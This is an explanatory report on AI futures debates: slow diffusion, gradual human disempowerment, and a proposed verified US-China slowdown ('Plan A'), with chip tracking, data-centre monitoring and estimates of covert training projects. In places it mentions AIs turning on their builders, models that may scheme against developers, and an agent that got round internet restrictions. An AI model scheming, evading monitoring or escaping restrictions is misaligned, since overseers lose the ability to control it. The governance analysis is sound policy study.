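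Companies' use of AI has grown faster than its reported effect on their profits. In its August 2026 survey, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share no higher than the year before. These are the companies' own estimates, and a company may struggle to separate AI's effect from other causes. Competition may also force companies to pass savings on to customers, in which case AI could make a country richer without raising profits.

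Software offers a more direct test, because developers leave records of their work. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang reported in 2026 that AI raised developers' coding activity by up to 180% but their software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

Bottlenecks could explain the gap between code and releases. Suppose coding takes 36% of the work behind a release, AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. Output then rises by a factor of

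1 / (0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8) ≈ 1.30,

which matches the 30%. Even infinitely fast coding would raise it by only 56%. This treats more coding activity as faster coding, when some of it may just be longer code. The downloads are a separate problem, since people don't have more time to try new programs just because developers release more of them.

### Research inside a few companies

A company that automates its own AI research doesn't need the rest of the economy to adopt anything, because it uses what it invents. If its agents write a better training program, it can start using the program the next day, without persuading a hospital board or waiting for a new law. In principle, research at one company could run at 50 times normal speed while most firms still didn't use AI.

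AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes roughly this reply. The *AI 2027* team expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become capable enough that the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe no longer apply. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that these limits come from the need for real-world data, experiments and permission, so improving the AI's design can't remove them. They doubt that anyone can build AGI entirely in a laboratory. Their argument is convincing for medicine, where a trial takes as long as patients take to recover. It is weaker for hacking, which an AI can practise on copies of real software, and for the parts of AI research that need only computers.

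Some technologies can also make a country more powerful with very little diffusion through its economy. In August 1945 the United States destroyed two cities with a technology that almost nobody outside a secret project understood. Building the bombs took a huge industrial economy, but thousands of firms didn't have to reorganise around nuclear physics. An AI cyberweapon might likewise need only one agency to use it. Ding's theory explains how one economy overtakes another, and doesn't rule out a sudden gain in power from a single weapon.

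The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* camps agree more about the near future than those titles suggest. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they jointly wrote that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as the best people. Both camps thought the world would probably look much the same in early 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their normal-technology view will have failed if strong AGI is in use within a decade.

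The adoption figures for 2026 therefore fit both views. Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow reorganisation and modest profits for decades, while *AI 2027* predicts them until shortly before a sweeping transformation. At a workshop in July 2025, writers from both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none.

Evidence from inside the AI companies would be more useful, because the two sides disagree about whether automated research can escape outside limits. Narayanan and Kapoor say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology), Narayanan defended the framework as correct "unless and until" such a break occurs. Both sides think a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and they want companies to tell the public promptly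 how capable their latest systems are.

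## People lose influence without anyone seizing power

Even if AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, it could eventually take over most of the work that makes people useful to firms and governments. In January 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could then permanently lose control of their future without a coup or an AI rebellion. Firms would replace staff to keep up with competitors, ministries would automate to save money, and each decision would look sensible to whoever made it.

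Institutions treat people well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them. Employers need fit, trained workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this need protects people more than votes and strikes do, and that it is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and pay for work has stayed at around 60% of GDP for a century. Ordinary people's jobs give them money to spend, so most production follows what they want. If AI did the work, the money would go mainly to whoever owned the AI, and production would follow what the owners wanted.

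A firm that keeps its human staff has to compete with firms that don't. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people, but software brings few such costs. The shift from people to AI can begin even before AI is good enough to replace them. A student who expects AI to translate better than she ever will has little reason to study translation, and firms have little reason to train her. Human translators then become scarcer, which gives firms another reason to use AI.

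Wages might rise for years before they fell, so rising pay would not show that workers were safe. While machines still can't do some tasks, the people who do those tasks can become more valuable. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages grow at first and then collapse before AI can do everything.

Companies that profit from automation can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. In this way, economic change speeds up changes in the state and in culture.

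### The state

Rulers who needed taxes, soldiers and skilled workers often had to give people something in return. The authoritarian governments of South Korea and Taiwan educated their workers, partly to compete economically, and both later became democracies. AI could generate tax revenue through company profits and do the work of soldiers and officials. A government would then lose less by neglecting schools or ignoring protests.

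Competition between countries also tends to reduce people's influence. A general who insists that humans make the decisions may fear losing to an army that decides faster, and a finance minister may fear that companies will move abroad if taxes on AI are too high. Elections could continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI to write and explain laws. Citizens might need AI even to find out what their rights were.

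The state could in turn speed up changes elsewhere. It could use AI to shape what people read, and it could subsidise automation to keep up with a rival, which would further weaken workers.

### Culture

Beliefs, customs and art have always needed people to pass them on. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their communities collapsed. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such an ideology going even with few human followers.

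A small example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became training data for later models. After a few lines of prompting, models from other companies could behave similarly. Sydney did little damage, but it survived partly because models could easily reproduce it.

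People also have good reasons to choose AI over each other. An AI companion is patient and available at any hour, and a publisher can use AI to produce a personalised story for almost nothing. As more people turn to AI for company and stories, those who would prefer human company or human art find less of it. People who regard AIs as trusted friends may also be less willing to vote for limits on them.

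Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state, the economy and culture may not keep each other in check, because using one to repair another can simply move the problem from one to the other. If a government protects people from manipulative AI content, it has to decide what they may see, which gives it power over its voters. If it replaces their wages with payments, they come to rely on the government for income just as it stops needing them.

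### From fewer junior jobs to a promise of survival

Rudolf Laine's scenario "A History of the Future, 2025–2040", published in early 2025, imagines how this might happen:

1. In 2026, firms almost stop hiring new software engineers. They keep the existing ones, partly because managers don't want smaller teams. The people who lose out are few, young and unlikely to vote, so politicians pay them little attention.
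2. In 2027, OpenAI sells a model that can do much office work for $500 a month. Many employees work shorter hours and supervise AIs, which they enjoy. A few politicians privately realise that an AI-powered country wouldn't be weaker if its population collapsed.
3. By 2028, an investor can launch a hundred AI-run businesses at once and keep the few that succeed. Talented founders without money have much less of an advantage.
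4. By 2029, AI produces most of the entertainment people see, and recommendation algorithms increasingly keep them content instead of angry. Many join small cults led by AI characters.
5. In the early 2030s, people still make the main strategic decisions in companies and governments, but AIs do most of the thinking behind those decisions and people delegate more to them over time.
6. Later, after a power struggle, the Chinese Communist Party promises that there will always be at least a billion Han Chinese, free to have children.

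A government that needed its people would have no reason to make the last promise. Laine told readers that the pride of political elites does much to protect people in the story. Its American leaders see themselves as lovers of freedom, and its Chinese leaders want their civilisation to continue. He compared this to early British opposition to slavery. According to a history he was reading, that opposition came more from Britons' image of themselves as a free people than from concern for the slaves.

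In this scenario, many people give instructions to many AIs, and the AIs mostly obey. But the people whose instructions bring in the most money and power have more to invest in the next round, so over time whatever grows fastest comes to dominate the world, even if nobody wanted that.

### Countries that live on oil

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxes on its citizens' work. It has to pay for wells, ports and guards, but better schools bring it little extra revenue. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect advanced AI to give every government, and many companies, the same incentive to neglect people. They point to the Democratic Republic of Congo, where nearly three quarters of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite the country's roughly $24 trillion of untapped minerals.

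Oil states differ widely in how well their people fare, though. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money.

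Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who explain such differences by how much rulers fear revolt. Oman's Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 in the middle of a rebellion, so he had a strong reason to win people over with public services. Drago and Laine doubt that rulers would have as strong a reason after AGI, because a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones would have less to fear from a rebellion.

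Norway had a stable democracy, an honest civil service and a critical press before it found oil. Its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Norway's experience fits research that Drago and Laine cite, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those with fairly strong democracies did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies, which would enter the age of AGI from a position more like Norway's than Equatorial Guinea's.

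But Norway gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil, compared with about 75% in Saudi Arabia. Its government still needs Norwegians to work and pay taxes, so Norway can't show what a democracy would do if it no longer needed its people. On the other hand, a badly governed country may depend on oil because no other industry can survive there, in which case the bad government came first.

Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to run its army and ministries.

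### What would have to be true

For this to happen, AI would have to replace people, not just make them more productive. If a few essential tasks always needed a person, the people who did them would keep some bargaining power. Air traffic controllers, for example, are a tiny part of the workforce, but they can close a country's airports. But the power of these few workers would not automatically protect everyone else.

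Competition would also have to put anyone who held back at a disadvantage. Drago and Laine draw on a theory that technology determines which kinds of society can survive. Bronze was scarce, so armies depended on a small elite in chariots, who held most of the power. Iron later let rulers arm far more people, and economic inequality fell. If AI gives an advantage to countries that don't rely on their people, countries that keep people in charge may have to change or lose.

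This pressure is weaker inside a single country, where the law can bind every firm equally. For generations, doctors and lawyers have used licensing rules to keep out competitors. Kulveit and colleagues think similar limits on AI would mostly delay the loss of influence, because as AI becomes more useful, a country gives up more by restricting it and companies gain more by evading the rules.

The scenario also depends on obedient AI serving narrow interests. An AI told to get the best return for a pension fund might sell the fund's shares in every firm that kept unnecessary staff. The fund's members would get good pensions, but their children would find it harder to get jobs. The AI would be aligned with the fund's managers, but nobody would have asked it to protect people's place in the economy.

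*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. Mass unemployment could cause a financial crisis or a revolt against data centres long before people became powerless. An interruption like that would give people time to change course, but they would still have to agree on what to change.

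### Could people protect themselves?

People who own shares in AI companies wouldn't need wages, but ownership doesn't guarantee influence when an economy is changing quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

Suppose a family's investments earn 30% a year. The family spends enough each year that its wealth grows by 25%, while AI-run companies reinvest everything. After 30 years the family is about 800 times richer, but its share of total wealth has changed by a factor of

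(1.25 / 1.30)³⁰ ≈ 0.31,

so it has lost more than two thirds of its share. Few families would complain about this, which is partly why Kulveit and colleagues think people might not notice their influence shrinking. They also worry about a worse outcome, in which AI-run companies outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. That is most dangerous for people who own nothing.

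Voters could also use aligned AI to defend themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Intelligence Curse* both recommend something like a personal AI that reads every bill, watches officials and negotiates for its user. But even an excellent AI negotiator can't get much for a user who has nothing the other side wants. Voters will have some bargaining power as long as elections decide who governs, because politicians will need their votes.

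Most pensioners do no paid work and few would fight in a war, yet democracies spend heavily on them. This suggests that votes can keep people influential even when they aren't economically useful. However, pensioners also have allies whom the state still needs, because they have relatives who work and most workers expect to retire one day. If nobody worked, voters would have to rely on the constitution and on whoever controlled the machines that enforced it.

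Redistribution looks easy in material terms. If AI made a country's economy 50 times larger, 2% of its output would equal everything the country produces today. Plan A includes a dividend for every citizen. The difficulty is making sure governments keep paying. Drago and Laine fear that a country with a generous basic income could fall behind one that spent the money on AI.

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the payment roughly in half, to about $1,000. Two years later he dropped his re-election campaign, and a candidate who had promised to restore the full dividend won. Voters could punish a cut, but since then the state has usually paid less than the old formula would require. Kulveit and his co-authors would add that people who receive such payments depend on the state more than it depends on them.

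There is a strong case for acting early, while governments still depend on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many important decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of some of them, and taxing AI revenue. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Drago and Laine expect companies to replace their staff from the bottom up, first by no longer hiring beginners, which is easier than firing anyone, and only later by laying off more senior people. The best-known American employment data fit the start of this pattern.

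*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studied payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. It found no widespread job loss, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The 19% decline is relative to employment in the less exposed occupations. If employment in those had grown by 10%, for example, employment in the exposed ones would have fallen by about 11% (1.10 × 0.81 ≈ 0.89). In an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported a relative decline of 16%, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. They also found that the declines were mostly in occupations where AI does the work itself instead of helping people do it.

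Other economists doubt that AI is the main cause. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, starting in 2022. But ChatGPT came out only on 30 November of that year. The Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates since March, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Remote work may also have made beginners harder to train.

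Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern when they left out technology firms and jobs suited to remote work, which weakens two of these explanations. Interest rates are harder to rule out, because firms of all kinds may postpone software projects when borrowing is expensive. But the Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024, and the gap has widened since August 2025. AI may have added to a decline that began for other reasons. Brookings, an American think tank, says research on AI and jobs is still at an early stage.

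Even if AI caused the whole gap, the data wouldn't show that people are losing influence. Firms may be replacing beginners while experienced staff become more productive, and young people may move into other work. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, far below the share that oil supplies in Norway or Saudi Arabia.

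## The United States and China agree to a verified slowdown

In most of the scenarios so far, leaders who might prefer to slow AI down keep going because a rival would gain from their caution. "AI 2040: Plan A", which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, describes how the United States and China could slow down together while each checks that the other is complying. In the story, they delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

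The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends this path but does not predict it. The announcement is subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of". The scenario assumes that American leaders make wise choices. Everyone else behaves as the authors expect they would in real life, which includes cheating when it benefits them. In Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo defended recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't listen.

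The text keeps changing, so accounts of it differ. Unless another source is named, the story's dates and amounts here come from *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), which describes the version of 4 October 2026. Hamamoto wrote that account with help from AI, so small details may be wrong.

### From an election to a handover

In 2027 Congress passes a transparency law that changes little. By 2028 AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election, and the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget. In 2029 the president proposes a joint halt, and China accepts. Both countries declare their chips and admit each other's inspectors. Companies stop training new models for about six months but keep running the ones they have. By the end of the year most of the world has joined the agreement, called the Consortium in the scenario.

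Training resumes in 2030 under new rules. Regulators slow research whenever they aren't confident that it is safe. Companies publish almost everything about how they train their models, but they keep the weights and customers' conversations private. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders by learning from what the others publish.

The Consortium also steers companies towards building bigger data centres rather than developing better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but nobody can recall a leaked algorithm.

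Both countries then raise a shared ceiling on how capable models may be. AI makes the American economy grow by about 50% in 2032, and the government pays every adult a dividend from permit fees on computing power and robots. The two countries stop raising the ceiling in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every field.

During this halt, huge numbers of expert-level AIs work on alignment. Because these AIs might not be trustworthy, they run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and AIs from other companies monitor them. If the alignment problem is still unsolved in 2040, the halt can continue. In the story, the researchers solve it, and regulators gradually hand institutions over to AIs until people can no longer shut the AIs down. The AIs go on to build superintelligence.

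### Why each government might sign

American officials in the story have lost control of events. They would like to regulate the companies, but their analysts warn that if the United States slowed down alone, China would overtake it. A deal removes that objection because both countries slow down.

Kokotajlo gave two further reasons in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published. He thinks that under present conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on the people who built them, whereas nuclear weapons rarely endanger the country that owns them. A president could also use a superintelligence to win a struggle at home, which would be hard to do with nuclear weapons. Americans outside the leading companies therefore have their own reasons to want a deal.

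China worries about unemployment, unrest and loss of control too. In the story, it also trails the United States in both AI models and chips, so Astral Codex Ten describes the deal as an enforced tie that suits the losing side.

Chinese leaders might not believe they are losing. A critic whose essay is also called *AI 2040* concedes that the United States is about eight months ahead in AI models, but points out that China leads in batteries, solar panels, electricity, industrial robots and much else. He doubts that China would accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to prevent a decline it doesn't expect. A co-author of the original *AI 2040* replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to sign.

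That reply is only partly reassuring. If one side thinks it is winning, a deal would require it to give up a lead it values, and if neither side is worried, neither will propose one. A deal looks easiest to reach when both governments are unsure who would win and afraid of what the winner would build.

Interests also differ within China. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement observed that Plan A would make ordinary Chinese people much richer while reducing the Communist Party leaders' power over them. Another commenter answered that those leaders would lose far more if America won the race. *Executive summary* predicts strong opposition from the leading AI companies in the United States, because they would have to give up their secrets and their lead.

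Kokotajlo compares Plan A to the wartime alliance between Washington and Moscow, in which officials planned together every day even though the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project. Hundreds of American and Chinese officials would likewise be in constant contact, instead of two leaders signing a treaty and leaving it to their inspectors.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors have to verify that declared chips are used only as their owners say, and that nobody has a large stock of undeclared chips.

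The two governments begin with the supply of new chips, which is the easiest part because so few companies design and make them. They put auditors in the factories and allow sales only to licensed customers.

Tracing chips already sold takes about a year. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 10,000 cost about $100 million. The threshold then falls to 0.001% of the world's AI compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents, which implies a world total of about 280 million. Analysts compare what the factories sold with what customers say they bought.

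About 1% of the compute sold is missing from these records, mostly because smugglers kept no customer lists or because owners scrapped old chips. Satellite images reveal data centres that hold half of the missing compute. To find the remaining 0.5%, both governments offer money and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward. In July, Astral Codex Ten estimated more cautiously that inspectors would fail to trace 1.5% of the chips.

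A government could also try to cheat by training a model on ordinary computers scattered around the world. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run across scattered sites reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and even that run used advanced AI chips. Plan A estimates that training a single frontier model on phones and personal computers would take 5–10% of all those in the world, which is more than any government could borrow in secret.

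Counting chips becomes harder as the world builds more of them. A hidden stock of one million H100-equivalents is about 0.36% of world compute when the total is 280 million. When the total reaches 60 billion in 2034, inspectors have to account for all but 0.002% of it to rule out a hidden stock of the same size.

### Watching the data centres

During the 2029 halt, inspectors only have to confirm that data centres are not training models. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange enormous amounts of data continuously, whereas a finished model can run on a small group of chips. A device that limits traffic between these groups therefore makes large training runs impractical while letting the data centre keep serving customers.

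Training is legal again after 2030, so inspectors have to know what each run does. In principle, they can record some of the data passing between chips and repeat a sample of the calculations on a computer that both sides trust. If the results don't match what the company declared, the chips were doing something else.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a similar scheme, with simple monitoring hardware in every data centre and one jointly verified data centre that can run checks without revealing secrets. It concludes that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology could be ready in one or two years. Kokotajlo puts the first round of hardware at several billion dollars and the later cost at 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre, which is little compared with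 what companies already spend on chips.

The same hardware could give governments access to nearly everything people do with AI, which in an economy that runs on AI is almost everything they do. The critic who doubted China's interest notes that the plan allows fully private use on only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Governments that had promised not to monitor the rest could secretly start. One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work with much more private use, and that surveillance would probably be worse in a race, where fewer companies control AI and the public knows less about it. That comparison is fair, but a government that broke its privacy promise would face no penalty like the one for breaking the deal.

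### Data centres within the rival's reach

Compute grows more than 200-fold between 2029 and 2034, and critics call the extra compute "dry tinder". If the deal then collapsed and the chips survived, the countries would resume racing with more than 200 times the computing power they had when they stopped. The new race could be much faster and more dangerous than the one the deal prevented.

The proposed solution is mutually assured compute destruction. China builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal fails, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its chips before they arrived. The United States would likewise destroy its chips in Mongolia. Each country keeps an agreed reserve of chips elsewhere, roughly in proportion to its strength before the deal, so the two would return to roughly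 their 2029 balance.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, explains the choice of countries. If the sites were far from the rival, the two armies might fight over them, or one country might keep its chips. If the sites were next to the rival, the owner could not defend them and would have strong reason to press the button. Under MAIM, countries also leave their projects vulnerable on purpose, but the rival carries out the attack.

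One of the main concerns in Tom Davidson's critique, "Plan A's problem with dry tinder", is whether agreed destruction is feasible. Thomas Larsen, the plan's lead author, accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if inspection and destruction both work reliably and fast growth brings large benefits.

Another reason to doubt that governments would destroy the data centres is that doing so would wreck their own economies. By 2035 AIs and robots do about 85% of all work, measured by its value. In a crisis, leaders might hesitate for an hour too long, or hope to keep the chips and negotiate.

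A government might also cause the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by ending the deal and leaving both countries without the chips. Chinese leaders might also fear that an unstable American president would end the deal on impulse. Both examples come from the critic, who thinks leaders would foresee these dangers and refuse to sign.

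### A covert project

Suppose one government hides 1.5% of the world's chips and trains a dangerous model in secret. In the story, the race would go from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year, so a reasonable yardstick is one year's work by the whole stock of 2029. At constant efficiency the hidden chips need

1 / 0.015 ≈ 67 years.

The time halves whenever better algorithms double the work a chip can do. The right-hand column uses 0.5%, the plan's median estimate of the share of the world's compute that a competent Chinese project could divert.

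| Efficiency compared with 2029 | Years needed with 1.5% | Years needed with 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 67 | 200 |
| Twice | 33 | 100 |
| 4 times | 17 | 50 |
| 8 times | 8 | 25 |
| 16 times | 4 | 13 |

In reality efficiency would rise while the project was running. If it doubles every year, a project with 1.5% finishes after T years, where

0.015 × (2ᵀ − 1) / ln 2 = 1,

which gives about five and a half years. If efficiency doubles every two years, the project takes about nine years, and if it doubles every three years, about twelve.

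Astral Codex Ten reports the authors' estimate as "somewhere north of a decade". If the project has 1.5% of the chips, the simple calculation gives that result only if efficiency doubles no more often than about once every two and a quarter years. *AI 2027* used a normal pace of one doubling a year. The estimate therefore depends on regulators slowing algorithmic progress to less than half its normal speed, or on the project having far fewer than 1.5% of the chips.

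The yardstick may be wrong in either direction. AI companies reportedly use only about half of their compute for research, so a covert project might need only half as much work. But a commenter on the announcement thought that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. At 2029 efficiency, a project that couldn't replace its chips would do 1.5% of the required work a year, or 7.5% before they failed. It would need algorithms about 13 times better to finish in time.

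Publishing research helps covert projects that violate the agreement. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that under full transparency, these projects could use 38% of the progress that legal companies make. If companies shut their researchers and auditors off from the outside world, the figure falls to 7%, but the public learns almost nothing about whether the models are safe. The paper favors openness, partly because it helps outsiders find secret loyalties in models.

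The same author puts the overall chance of a covert project overtaking the legal ones, or coming close enough to force them to act, at about 20%. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that the team's members had different intuitions about this and remain very uncertain. The halt at expert level adds to the danger because a covert project keeps advancing after 2035 while the legal companies are stopped.

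### Judging what is dangerous

A monitoring device can show that a company is training a model, but people still have to decide whether the training is safe. *Total research transparency would be nice* says the Consortium would rely mainly on published research to decide what to regulate. Experts everywhere would see what a company is trying, argue about it and press their governments to act.

In 2031, for instance, a Chinese company comes close to building AI that keeps learning while people use it. This would be very valuable, but models are tested for safety before release, and one that keeps learning could change afterwards. Chinese regulators approve the research, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

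The critic objects that this isn't a procedure. Countries sign agreements partly to replace such contests of strength with rules, as the World Trade Organization does for trade disputes. Without rules, two governments that disagree about an experiment have few options between making a telephone call and destroying the data centres. But a voting system that suited one government would probably be unacceptable to the other.

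One author answered that the team had debated how much structure to propose. The team would welcome a better design, but thinks openness and bargaining are already a large improvement on secrecy and racing. That may be true, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to sign. The lack of rules seems a serious gap in the plan, because borderline research would cause frequent arguments.

The evidence in such arguments would often be unclear, as it is under MAIM. The critic compares this to nuclear deterrence with a panel of quarrelling experts instead of radar.

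Another commenter imagined an ordinary case in which an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training data method that makes its chatbot smoother. Some academics suspect the method has also made the model smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and is busy with complaints about bias, and by the time it raises the matter, European and American companies have copied the method. Months later, tests suggest that the new models may be more inclined to scheme against their developers. The president would then have to threaten a crisis over a test score. The commenter concluded that this kind of regulation might slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most.

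According to the calculation for covert projects, a ten-year deal needs a factor of about two if a cheating party has 1.5% of the chips, so a factor of two leaves almost no margin.

### Better algorithms

A more serious worry is that someone could discover how to build superintelligence on modest hardware, in which case restricting large data centres would no longer control AI. One commenter therefore proposes limiting cutting-edge research to people with security clearances and making it a crime to spread the results, much as the United States has long restricted knowledge about nuclear weapons.

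Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect transparency to slow research, since a company gains less from an invention that its competitors can copy at once. But scientists like to publish, and many of the advances behind today's AI came from companies that gave their discoveries away. Romeo Dean, one of those colleagues, conceded in a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation rather than transparency.

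In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan argues that sudden inventions of algorithms that need far less compute have been rare, and that nothing in Plan A makes them more likely. If American and Chinese officials kept such an algorithm secret, each government could run it on a few hidden machines without the other noticing. Nobody in the debate has a good answer for such a breakthrough, so any slowdown is partly a bet that one won't happen soon.

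### The authors' odds

The authors put the odds of something like Plan A happening at 5–20% in the July interview and 3–15% in the October version. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does happen, which he compares to Russian roulette (one in six, or about 17%).

Eli Lifland compared Plan A with the main alternatives. The table shows his median estimates of how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. The last column shows the range of odds five authors gave for each plan actually happening.

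| Plan | Avoids takeover by misaligned AI | Leads to a great future | Odds of happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and spend the longer lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow American companies by law | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at almost full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

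Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A beats Plans B to D. All five authors think Plan D is the most likely.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* is far more hopeful. It estimates a 95% chance of a great future, but only if governments carry out the plan well for ten years. It gives 50% for a crude slowdown that caps all compute, including compute for safety research, and 20% for a race. On these figures, a crude slowdown adds 30 percentage points over a race, and using the time well adds another 45.

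Carrying out the plan for ten years would be difficult. One of the authors estimates that the deal has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within its first decade, which is equivalent to about 7% a year. If that risk is independent of the 20% risk from covert projects, the chance of avoiding both is

0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4,

or 40%. History gives some support for this pessimism. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted for about three decades before the last one expired in 2026, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran began to fall apart within about three years.

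### Plan S and the draft treaty

If AI is this dangerous, governments could stop developing it. In Plan S, a new American president announces that nobody should "build god", and China agrees. Inspectors trace AI chips to make sure nobody uses them for large training runs, and governments ban research into better algorithms. People keep today's AI and can use about twice as much of it, because companies no longer need chips for training. AI research becomes as disreputable among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists. Progress continues in secret, but at no more than a tenth of its former speed.

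The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers also criticised MAIM, has drafted a treaty along similar lines. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research until the world can develop superintelligence safely. Countries could keep using current AI systems that are safe. Because the members wouldn't trust each other, much of the treaty concerns verification.

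A halt is easier to check than Plan A. *AI 2040 transparency plan* notes that inspectors could enforce a halt with declarations and visits, without seeing anyone's algorithms. They would not have to judge whether an experiment was safe, because all large experiments would be illegal. The plan's own halt in 2029 works this way.

Plan A says that Plan S might be better than its own proposal. It still argues for its own, on the expectation that any deal will eventually fail. If the race resumed after ten years of Plan A, researchers would have studied AIs close to the dangerous ones and used them to work on alignment, so they would know more than after ten years of Plan S. The case for Plan S is stronger if the deal could last for generations, or if expert-level AIs are already too dangerous to build.

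Covert projects also matter more under a halt. In Plan A, a covert project with 100,000 advanced chips faces legal AIs that run on billions of chips. In Plan S, nobody else is improving their AI, so the same project could slowly pull ahead of the rest of the world.

One commenter suggests that governments reduce both dangers by destroying chip factories, the machines inside them and many of the existing chips. If the deal then failed, countries would need perhaps 10 to 20 years to rebuild the chip industry and train frontier models again, which would give diplomats time to revive the agreement. One of the authors called this plausibly as good as Plan A or better. It would cause a huge stock market crash and a long shortage of computers, so the public would have to be much more frightened than it is in the Plan A story to accept this.

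### Pauses and talks in 2026

Some people who build AI have begun to ask for a slowdown. IFP, an American think tank, reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies urged the US government to develop the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They didn't ask for an immediate halt.

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and eventually cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what its competitors did. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment, but Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down.

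Companies also stopped some of their own work. OpenAI's two-week pause in August covered only one kind of training, though the company also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. That month Anthropic suspended outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI said it would pause most work on its most capable models after one of its agents got round internet restrictions, and it later shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

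These pauses followed particular accidents, and each company decided for itself when to stop and restart. Competitors could carry on, and for most of the companies, outsiders had only the company's word about what it had stopped. Plan A's halt binds everyone and lets rivals inspect each other. Still, the pauses are evidence that a frontier company might stop voluntarily.

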